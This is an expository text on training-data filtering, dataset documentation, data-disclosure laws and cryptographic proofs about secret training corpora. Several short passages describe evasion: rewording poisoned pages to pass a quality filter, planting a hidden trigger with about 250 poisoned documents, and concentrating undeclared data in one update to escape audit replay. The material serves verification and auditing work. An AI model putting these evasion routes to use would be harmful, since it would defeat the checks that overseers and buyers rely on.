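More recent audits compare filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on text from Common Crawl and counted the mentions of known people each removed. Five of the filters target harmful language, and two favour text that resembles a reference set.

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
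|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words (also used for C4) | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The harm filters removed more mentions of women, and the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Because the quality filters remove much more text, a developer who uses both may end up with a larger share of mentions of women than before. The quality filters did little to remove harmful language. The Wikipedia-based one kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

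In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four harm filters on sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. They conclude that such filters erase marginalised groups. But the comparison leaves out sentences that none of the filters flagged, so it does not show what share of all mentions of transgender people the filters would remove.

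Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the error rate for ordinary flagged text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students' reasons also conflicted in a way that better software could not have resolved. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treat people as commodities, but kept others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

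Filters can also score a document higher for its style alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the documents rose above the threshold. Some may have become clearer and therefore better training material, but an attacker could reword poisoned pages in the same way to get them past the filter.

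### What filtering gains

Developers keep using these filters because models trained on filtered text usually do better on standard tests. The FineWeb team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of its corpora. FineWeb-Edu raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, it matched another web corpus's final result with almost ten times fewer tokens.

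DCLM, the corpus from the DataComp-LM project, defines quality differently. *SmolLM2* (2025) explains that DCLM's classifier learned from instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. In the SmolLM2 team's tests, FineWeb-Edu did better on academic questions and DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. The team combined them in a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reported that its filter produced significantly better results than random selection on eight common tests, for models of several sizes.

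Much of the benefit seems to come from removing bad pages. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on more and more strictly filtered data. Scores on school science questions generally rose, but with most reference sets the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves. This is partly because the filter's formula gives a page a high score only if it resembles the good texts and is also unlike the typical crawled page, so the filter selects for just part of the reference set.

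*FineVision* (2025), which describes a collection of image and text data, reports that filtering the data by a model's quality ratings was ineffective. It also cites research in which restricting image data to English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but reduced performance for poorer groups, so a higher average score can hide worse results for some users.

The best threshold also depends on how much computing power the developer has. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted this rule for one collection of web text:

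best percentage to keep ≈ 0.006 × C^0.14

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The rule gives about 10% at 10²³ operations and about 14% at ten times as many, since 10^0.14 is about 1.38. For another collection, the best percentage at 10²³ operations was about 30%.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and trained models repeatedly on the full sample and on five filtered versions. Small models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text, even though the researchers tested them on predicting text from cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu. Larger models could also learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

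This doesn't make filters obsolete for current developers. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full Common Crawl collection they sampled, with 240 trillion tokens, might become the best choice once training uses about 10³⁰ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 10,000 times fewer. The experiments also measured prediction and test scores, not whether the models treated people fairly or repeated abuse.

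Skipping the quality filter is also a choice, because the developer then accepts whatever mix of text the crawler collected, including spam and pornography. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that some selection is unavoidable when building a corpus. Of the models trained on the two FineWeb corpora, the one trained on the less filtered corpus was better at predicting both tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist content. A developer who wants the tweets without the abuse needs a more precise filter, and has to decide what counts as abuse.

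### Filtering for safety

Developers usually acknowledge that safety filters involve value judgements. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports blocking websites where more than 0.1% of pages named a dating site or more than 0.5% contained a forbidden expression, and accepting the loss of many harmless sites to reduce harmful behaviour in the finished models. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) treats such errors as more of a problem, noting that common blocklists include popular blogging platforms. Both positions are reasonable, and which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

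Other filters remove dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models lacked much of the knowledge in that text, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Such filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can often undo safety training by training the model further. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so filtering needs other safeguards alongside it.

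Removing harmful text also has drawbacks. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a study in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. Mohri and colleagues cite another, which argues that models trained on some toxic text are easier to correct afterwards. Filters can also remove medical knowledge. One toxicity filter flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one of the students wanted to keep for people who have warts. A medical assistant would need that sentence, though a children's tutor might not.

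### What a signed filter would establish

Developers could sign the filter's code, the reference texts, the trained classifier and the threshold. For FineWeb-Edu, the record would also need the instructions given to Llama 3, the model's exact version and its 460,000 ratings. Anyone with these files could score a page and see whether the filter would have kept it. With an attestation that this code produced the corpus, outsiders would know which choice the developer made and that the filter applied it.

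Such records would make audits much easier. Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild the GPT-3 filter from a description, and Lucy and colleagues found that some filters were described too vaguely to reproduce exactly. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and found that recent ones tended to disclose less about filtering. Access to the rejected pages also helps auditors. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed only because they had a version of the corpus made without it.

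The signatures would verify whichever filter the developer had chosen, whether it used a threshold of 2, 3 or 4 or removed every page mentioning gay people, just as they would verify wrong labels. An audit can also measure the share of each group's pages that passes the filter and the filter's effect on test scores. Even complete figures would not settle how many points on a science test justify losing a third of a community's pages, because that depends on the model's purpose and on how much weight its developer gives to the people affected.

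Different people are entitled to judge different parts of the choice. A hospital buying a medical assistant can judge whether the filter has removed too much medicine, because it knows what its staff and patients will ask, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the remaining text represents transgender people fairly. Stranisci and colleagues argue that members of affected groups should have a say in how a corpus represents them. Those members may disagree with one another, as the two students sometimes did, and some may not want their writing in the corpus at all. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon could also harm people who will never use the model, which is a good reason to involve public authorities as well as the developer and its customers.

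A signature can record who approved the filter and for what purpose, so people who object know whom to hold responsible, but it can't give the signer authority to decide for other people.

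## Dataset documentation and disclosure laws

Dataset documentation describes a dataset's purpose, how its makers collected and labelled the data, what is missing, and which uses they advise against. People have to write this down because a hash can't show why somebody built a dataset or who should avoid using it. A signature can then show who wrote the documentation. Its contents bear directly on fitness, but they can be incomplete or wrong.

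### Datasheets, Croissant and business standards

An electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. The paper's questions about a dataset fall into seven groups, most of which cover both origin and fitness.

| Group | Questions about origin | Questions about fitness |
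|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and who paid for it? | For what purpose? |
| Composition | Does it depend on outside resources, such as links? | Is it a representative sample, and how did anyone check? What errors and gaps does it have? |
| Collection | How and when did the makers collect the data, and did people consent? | How did they choose the sample? Did anyone validate the data? |
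| Cleaning and labelling | What did the makers do to the raw data, and did they keep the originals? | Does the processing suit the user's task? |
| Uses | Who has used the dataset, and for what? | For which tasks should nobody use it? |
| Distribution | Which licences and restrictions apply? | |
| Maintenance | Who maintains the dataset? | Is there a list of known errors, and will anyone correct them? |

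Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They oppose automating the process because they want dataset makers to think about the questions before they start collecting data. They do not intend a datasheet to be proof of what a dataset contains or a provenance record.

Croissant, a format that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support, puts dataset documentation into labelled fields, which software can search and compare more easily than prose. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1, of which 10 are basic descriptions and 20 belong to a "responsible AI" extension. The fields for creator, collection method and collection dates concern a dataset's origin, while those for limitations, missing data, intended uses and annotation analysis concern its fitness. Platforms can fill in some basic fields by reading the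 data files, but somebody has to supply most of the rest. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a shorter set of standards in 2024 for data that businesses buy and share. The standards group their fields under source, provenance and use. Nearly all the fields concern origin or permission, such as the issuer, dates, consent documents and licence. The field for intended use comes closest to describing fitness, but it records the use the issuer had in mind, not how well the data serve it.

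### How complete and accurate documentation is

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is the largest study of dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on Hugging Face. It covers 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% of them had a card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, so most users probably had some documentation. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. The section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. The study measured whether each section had content and how long it was, but did not check whether the content was true.

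Papers about datasets seem to do better on limitations. Arda and colleagues examined 602 of them, mostly for popular datasets, and found that they documented 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields on average. More than 90% of the papers discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter stated when the data were collected or which data were missing. These figures are approximate, because a language model read the papers and people checked its answers for only 102 of them. Of the checkers' ratings, 83% accepted the model's answer as fully correct. The checkers also disagreed systematically about whether a dataset's "publisher" was the site that hosts it, the venue that published the paper or the authors' employer. Even a field about origin can therefore need a clearer definition to be filled in correctly.

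Other recent studies also find gaps in the documentation fields that matter for fitness. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that data cards cover technical details more fully than privacy, legal matters and limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined 97,940 automatically generated lists of the components of Hugging Face models and found that dataset declarations were largely missing. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical imaging datasets against a standard it was proposing, and they averaged 8% for provenance and 25% for quality documentation. Low scores against a newly proposed standard are not surprising, but two of the four datasets had no quality documentation at all, such as how often annotators agreed, which a hospital would want to know.

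It is harder to find out whether the completed fields are correct. Researchers have closely checked one field, licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the initiative's first audit, traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% had no stated licence, a share the auditors reduced to 30% by searching the creators' own papers and pages. Among the Hugging Face licences that the auditors analysed, 66% belonged to a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, and the site's version was often more permissive.

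Anyone can compare a short licence entry with the author's own statement, so these error rates are a bad sign for fields that are harder to check. But many datasets had been repackaged as they passed between several people, and the original authors may describe their data more accurately than later uploaders do. Mahari and colleagues also warn that the authors' own licences may not be valid, since authors don't always hold the copyright in what they collected.

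Even a carefully written datasheet can contain errors. "Datasheets for Datasets" by Gebru and colleagues includes a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. One answer in it gives the number of people as 5,749, but a table gives 5,649. The datasheet also lists 1,680 people with several pictures and 4,069 with one, which add up to 5,749, so a reader can find the misprint without opening the dataset.

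### The claims on one dataset card

The dataset card for the Korean edition of NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* describes a million invented South Korean adults for use in training AI models. The card's claims need different kinds of checking.

| Kind of claim | Examples from the card | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable from the bytes | There are a million records and 209,167 different full names, and nobody is under 19 | Counting |
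| Checkable only with outside evidence | The makers used official statistics and Google's Gemma 4 model. The age structure matches South Korea's | Records of how the makers generated the data, and the official statistics |
| Matters of judgement | The dataset broadly reflects the country's diversity and can help reduce bias | Agreeing on a purpose, on which biases matter and on how close a match has to be |

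Even the claims about bytes need checking, since the card gives the number of demographic and geographic fields as 34 in one place and 35 in another.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, tested claims that require outside evidence. The audit covers the smaller base version of the dataset, which the company released in the same week. The shares of each age group, sex and province matched official statistics closely, but combinations of characteristics often did not. Women made up 29% of machine operators in the dataset and 10% in the official figures. About 1% of men aged 19 to 25 in the dataset were on active military duty. Bae estimates that the true figure is 26% to 29% for men aged 19 to 22, the ages when most do compulsory service.

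A dataset can have the right totals but the wrong combinations. Suppose that of 1,000 workers, 500 are women and 100 are machine operators, and that 10 of the operators are women. A program that ignored sex when it assigned occupations would make about 50 of the operators women. The dataset would still have exactly 500 women and 100 operators, so checking each total separately would find no problem.

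NVIDIA made a weaker assumption than this and disclosed it in its card. It assumed that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a person's detailed occupation independently, without combined effects. Bae used that disclosure to decide which combinations to test. A frank description of a dataset's weak points gives an auditor somewhere to start, which is a large part of what documentation adds to a signature. The audit also has limits. Bae had to sort 2,120 job descriptions into official categories, and one formal pass-or-fail result depended on how he sorted them, though the finding that women were overrepresented in male-dominated jobs did not.

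Whether the dataset is suitable depends on the use. It may work well for giving test users of a chatbot plausible names and ages, but it would mislead anyone simulating a survey of working women. Promotional material can omit such distinctions. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics with Synthetic Personas* (2026), a tutorial for the base version, calls every persona "demographically accurate". Only a collection of personas can match a population, and the claim is too strong even for this whole collection. The tutorial also lists 25 districts, while the card for the extended version lists 252.

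If the company signed its card together with the dataset's root hash, readers could be sure who wrote the card, its exact wording and which version it described. Knowing the version is useful here because the base version has an open Creative Commons licence, while the extended version has the company's own licence. But readers would still need to check all three kinds of claim in the card, even the number of fields.

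### California's AB 2013 and the EU template

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The law covers systems released since 2022 that are available to Californians, whether or not users pay, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. This duty is separate from Article 10's requirements for high-risk systems.

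| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A "high-level summary" in the developer's own format | A standard form |
| Matters of origin | Sources or owners, collection dates, purchases and licences, copyright, personal information, synthetic data | Main public datasets, licensed data, the largest crawled websites, user data, synthetic data |
| Matters closer to fitness | How the datasets serve the system's purpose, types and approximate number of data points, cleaning | Types and approximate amounts of data, languages, removal of illegal content |
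| Who enforces it | No agency named in the law. The state's attorney general can sue under general consumer law | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Neither law requires an error rate for labels or a comparison of the data with the people a model will serve. The EU form is more useful to auditors because its answers are comparable and it lists the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. The list leaves out most small sites, which may be the main source of text in some smaller languages.

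AB 2013's sponsor wanted consumers to be able to judge whether to have confidence in an AI system, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. The bill became vaguer in the legislature. After objections about trade secrets, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and exact counts with general ranges, according to Shen and colleagues.

In January 2026, Shen and colleagues reviewed the statements published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI briefly listed broad categories, such as public data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the statements was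 specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. A buyer deciding whether a model suits Turkish speakers would learn very little from a list of broad categories.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 forces companies to reveal trade secrets and to speak against their will. It also argued that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers. That last argument has some force, given how little the published statements contain.

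The European Commission gained the power to fine providers over their summaries in August 2026, a year after the duty to publish them began. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet a breach. In California, private parties can also sue, but they must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and can win only an injunction or restitution.

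### Three gaps in transparency policy

Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws fall short in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's aims and what it makes companies disclose. Shen and colleagues match each aim with the least disclosure that would achieve it. A written statement is enough to tell people whether a company trains on personal data, but people who want to know whether it trained on their own data need some way to query the dataset. To check whether a corpus is representative, an auditor needs either the full data or a sufficiently large random sample, and the laws Shen and colleagues examined do not require companies to disclose either.

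The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents are in Swahili, the language's share of the corpus is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. But the auditor has to be sure that the documents were chosen at random, because a developer could pick flattering ones. The auditor also needs a target to compare the result with, as in the audits of geography and language. Article 74 of the AI Act does give national authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply, but it doesn't give the public or most buyers a sample.

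The enforcement gap is about whether companies comply and whether anyone can check their statements. Shen and colleagues see a warning in food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in a product off the shelf, but outsiders with access only to a finished model can rarely verify claims about its training data. Government agencies also have few AI specialists.

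The impact gap occurs when accurate disclosures change nothing. Most consumers won't read a long list of data sources, and those who do may find that every competing model uses similar data. Companies may also change their wording instead of their data. After US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more products listed it, because overstating its presence was less risky for companies than leaving it out. A developer could protect itself in the same way by stating that its data "may contain" errors, bias and personal information, which is true of almost any large corpus. Shen and colleagues recommend clear aims, standard forms, and disclosures designed for experts such as journalists and researchers, who can interpret them for everyone else.

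### Liability for false statements

A signature may still make a statement more credible by making it easier to punish a lie. If a supplier signs the claim that at most 1% of a dataset's labels are wrong, it can't later deny the claim or say that it meant another version. The same claim on a web page is weaker evidence, because the owner can edit the page unnoticed. The 2025 security guidance relies partly on such commitments when it calls for curators to certify their data.

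Ignoring reputation, a dishonest supplier gains from a false claim if:

extra profit > chance of having to pay × amount payable

Suppose the claim about labels lets a supplier charge $200,000 more, but the supplier owes $2 million under the contract if the claim is false. If there is a 5% chance that the buyer discovers the errors and wins in court, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, so lying is profitable. At 20%, the expected cost is $400,000, so lying loses money. With a single AB 2013 penalty of $2,500, lying would be profitable even if the state were certain to win, although a court might count many violations.

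The claim therefore has to be precise enough to be proved false, and someone has to be able and willing to test it. A buyer who rechecks 200 random labels should find about two mistakes if the error rate is 1% and about ten if it is 5%. A buyer can't test "high-quality data" this way, and courts are likely to treat that phrase as opinion. Competitors may have the knowledge and motive to challenge a claim, and US law lets a company sue a rival over misleading product labels, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. The signer also has to be within reach of a court and able to pay, so a signature from an anonymous account or a company without assets adds little.

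When these conditions hold, suppliers with bad labels have a reason not to sign, so a signed claim becomes better evidence that the labels are good.

Liability can also make documentation worse. A company that truthfully discloses that it used copyrighted books or personal data may help someone sue it. Shen and colleagues think a developer might rationally accept a small penalty for saying too little to avoid a much larger copyright claim. Gebru and colleagues met the same worry early on and, on legal advice, replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones, so that dataset makers would not have to judge whether they had complied with the law. Longpre and colleagues suggest that authorities consider a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to organisations that disclose the necessary information about their datasets. The protection would have to exclude false statements,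 or it would remove the reason to believe the disclosures.

Many wrong statements are honest mistakes. A supplier whose annotators all label vans as trucks may believe its labels are 99% correct. The threat of a fraud claim won't stop it from signing, because fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness. A contractual warranty usually applies whatever the supplier believed, so it gives the supplier a reason to check its labels before signing. Buyers who want that protection should ask for a warranty that states an error rate, defines an error and includes an agreed way to measure it.

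## Proofs about a training corpus that stays secret

A buyer can recheck 200 random labels only if the supplier lets somebody see them. Many suppliers can't or won't, because the records belong to patients or the corpus is a trade secret. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove, without revealing the data, that a developer trained a particular model on a particular corpus, or that the corpus has some measurable property, such as equal numbers of men and women. A supplier could prove either claim without the other, for instance by proving that a balanced dataset exists and then training on a different one.

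### How a proof can hide the data

Both kinds of proof usually start with a commitment, a short value such as a Merkle root that fixes the data without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces a verifier that a stated computation on the committed data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for neural networks. The prover first turns the computation into equations in whole-number arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime. Much of the remaining work is proving that long sums are correct, using a procedure called sumcheck.

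A count of women in four records shows the idea. The records are 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 marks a woman. The supplier treats them as the values of a formula at the four corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square:

f(x, y) = 1 − y + xy

1. The supplier commits to f and claims that the four corner values add up to 3.
2. It sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 1 + x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
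3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and works out that g(5) = 6.
4. The supplier sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 1 + 4y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 5 = 6.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and works out that h(3) = 13. The supplier proves from its commitment that f(5, 3) is also 13.

A supplier who claimed four women would have to send a false formula in step 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie goes undetected in a round only if the verifier picks that point, which is extremely unlikely among about 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. Each round halves the problem, so a million records need only 20 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the messages, so the verifier learns only the total.

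Training is much harder to prove than a count because the proof must cover every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and can run on one graphics processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

### Proofs that a model came from a corpus

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the trainer keeps the data from the public but gives it to a trusted auditor, along with the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor then checks whether this record is genuine.

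Before training, the trainer hashes every document and uses the combined result, with a short random number, to set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would give a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same run. The auditor then uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it:

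memorisation of a document = average error on unseen text − error on that document

This value should jump in the first copy saved after the trainer claims to have used the document. If something looks wrong, the auditor repeats that stretch of training and compares the results.

These checks detected when the researchers had spliced runs together or claimed to use data they had left out. Undeclared extra data are harder to find. The auditor can't test the model's memory of documents nobody has mentioned, and repeating a stretch of training helps only if that stretch used the extra data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small additions, including copyrighted text and hidden triggers. It therefore couldn't rule out the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

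A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need to trust an auditor with the data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) define it as a proof that shows a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the data. Most such protocols prove every training step, so the proving work grows with the length of the run. They also don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

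Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, present Kaizen, a system that proves each training step and combines the proofs into one. However long the training lasted, the final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to check. The preprint reports that proving each step takes 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and a later paper cites about 15. At 15 minutes and 16 images per step, one pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month.

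Proofs for language models mostly cover fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that each update used only records from an approved set and kept to agreed quotas. The proof fails if the trainer swaps in another record, skips an update or changes the settings. But it starts from a finished base model, so it doesn't cover the much larger corpus used to train that model.

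*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model's answers to a dataset signed by an authority, such as a hospital, in under a second and without proving the training steps. It gives a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to that dataset. This does not by itself rule out training on an anonymous forum as well, so it is weaker evidence about what else went into the model than a proof of the training steps would be.

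*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training code and, at every update, records hashes and compact summaries of the data and of the model before and after. The program replays about 1% of updates, selecting them at random after the trainer has committed to them. Liu and Sharma report that this caught undeclared text almost every time when it was present in the amounts a poisoning attack would use.

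They had spread that text evenly over the run, which matters. If a trainer adds undeclared text to k updates, the chance that the program replays at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^k

This gives a 92% chance of detection for 250 updates but only 1% for one. A large batch could hold 250 short documents, so a trainer who put them all in one update would probably escape detection, provided the poison still worked when concentrated that way.

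The record can also help to show that a trainer did *not* use a given text. It contains a hash for every run of tokens of a chosen length, and a verifier can search these hashes for a text such as a test question. This works even if the verifier has only the finished model and the record. Liu and Sharma note that earlier statistical methods could usually give evidence only that a trainer had used a text. But the search finds only exact wording, so it would miss the paraphrase about Janet's ducks. The method also depends on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate or alter this program.

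The table gives only a rough comparison of the reported overheads, because the hardware and tasks differ. Xia and colleagues' review includes VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning.

| Method | What it checks | Largest model shown (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data order and memorisation, with some retraining | 1 billion | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any retraining |
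| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million | 22 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | Every fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every fine-tuning step, and the rules on data | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of training steps | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

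At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take 34 to 69 hours. That may be acceptable for a medical model that a company fine-tunes once. These systems are far from being able to prove every step of a frontier model's main training.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has "proof of training" in its name, but it proves how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses. The main computations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't involve the training data, so it gives a buyer no evidence of the corpus's contents or provenance.

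### Inferring proportions from a model

The second claim, about the corpus's properties, is closer to fitness. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) were motivated by Article 10's requirement that data have appropriate statistical properties. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, they asked how a supplier could show a customer or regulator, without handing over its training data, that, for example, half the people in it are women.

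Their cheapest method turns a privacy attack into an audit. A model's parameters carry traces of the make-up of its training data, and the verifier can learn to read them:

1. The verifier obtains its own data from the same population as the supplier's.
2. It draws many datasets from them with different shares of women and trains about 1,000 small models.
3. It trains a classifier to recognise, from the parameters in a model's first layer, whether the share of women was the required one.
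4. It applies the classifier to the supplier's model.

Exact shares were too hard to recognise, so for most targets the researchers also accepted the neighbouring values. A supplier required to have 50% women would also pass with 40% or 60%. The researchers then set the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of the models that missed the target, and counted how many of the models that met it were accepted.

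| Data and property | Low target | Middle target | High target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, share of female patients | 96% (at 20%) | 53% (at 50%) | 95% (at 80%) |
| Census records, share of women | 100% (at 0%) | 13% (at 50%) | 100% (at 100%) |
| Census records, share of white people | 100% (at 0%) | 10% (at 50%) | 100% (at 100%) |

The method works well at extreme proportions, such as a corpus with no women, but few buyers want those. At 50% women in the census data, the classifier accepts 13% of the compliant models and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6, so if half of all suppliers comply, an acceptance raises the probability that a supplier complies from 50% to only 72%.

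A dishonest supplier could also cheat by slightly changing a model's first layer and retraining the others. In some tests, this made the classifier accept nearly every non-compliant model, with little loss of accuracy. Training the classifier on such altered models stopped the attack in many cases. Duddu and colleagues consider this classifier robust, but for some shares in the census data it still accepted about a third of the altered models.

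### Computing proportions on hidden data

The alternative is to count the records themselves under secure two-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a result together although neither can see the data. The supplier splits each value into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, ignoring multiples of some fixed number. With 100 as that number, three records of 1, 0 and 1 could become:

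| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's shares | 37 | 12 | 95 | 44 |
| Server B's shares | 64 | 88 | 6 | 58 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each server sees only meaningless numbers, but the servers' sums combine to give the correct total of two women. The servers compare the share of women with the requirement in a similar way.

They then train the model together on the same hidden shares, and the verifier confirms that it gives the same answers as the one on sale. Otherwise, a supplier could submit a balanced dataset for the count and sell a model trained on a different one.

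This method makes no false acceptances or rejections by construction, if both servers follow the protocol and don't pool their shares. Counting takes about 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training took 1,081 to 2,110 seconds and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes for each model, and these were small networks with about three layers of trainable parameters. Almost all the time and communication needed to prove a proportion therefore goes into proving that the supplier trained on the data it counted. A buyer who only wants the dataset and will do the training can skip that part.

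Duddu and colleagues combine the two methods. In one version, every supplier takes the classifier test, which needs less computation than the cryptographic one and is set to accept 5% of noncompliant suppliers. Rejected suppliers may ask for the cryptographic test, so no compliant supplier fails if all those wrongly rejected appeal. In the other version, the classifier test is set to reject only 5% of compliant suppliers, and the verifier runs random cryptographic checks on accepted suppliers. The amount of computation saved depends on the target. When the target is 50% women in the census data, the hardened classifier accepts 14% of compliant models, so 86 of every 100 compliant suppliers would still need the cryptographic test.

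### Other attested measurements

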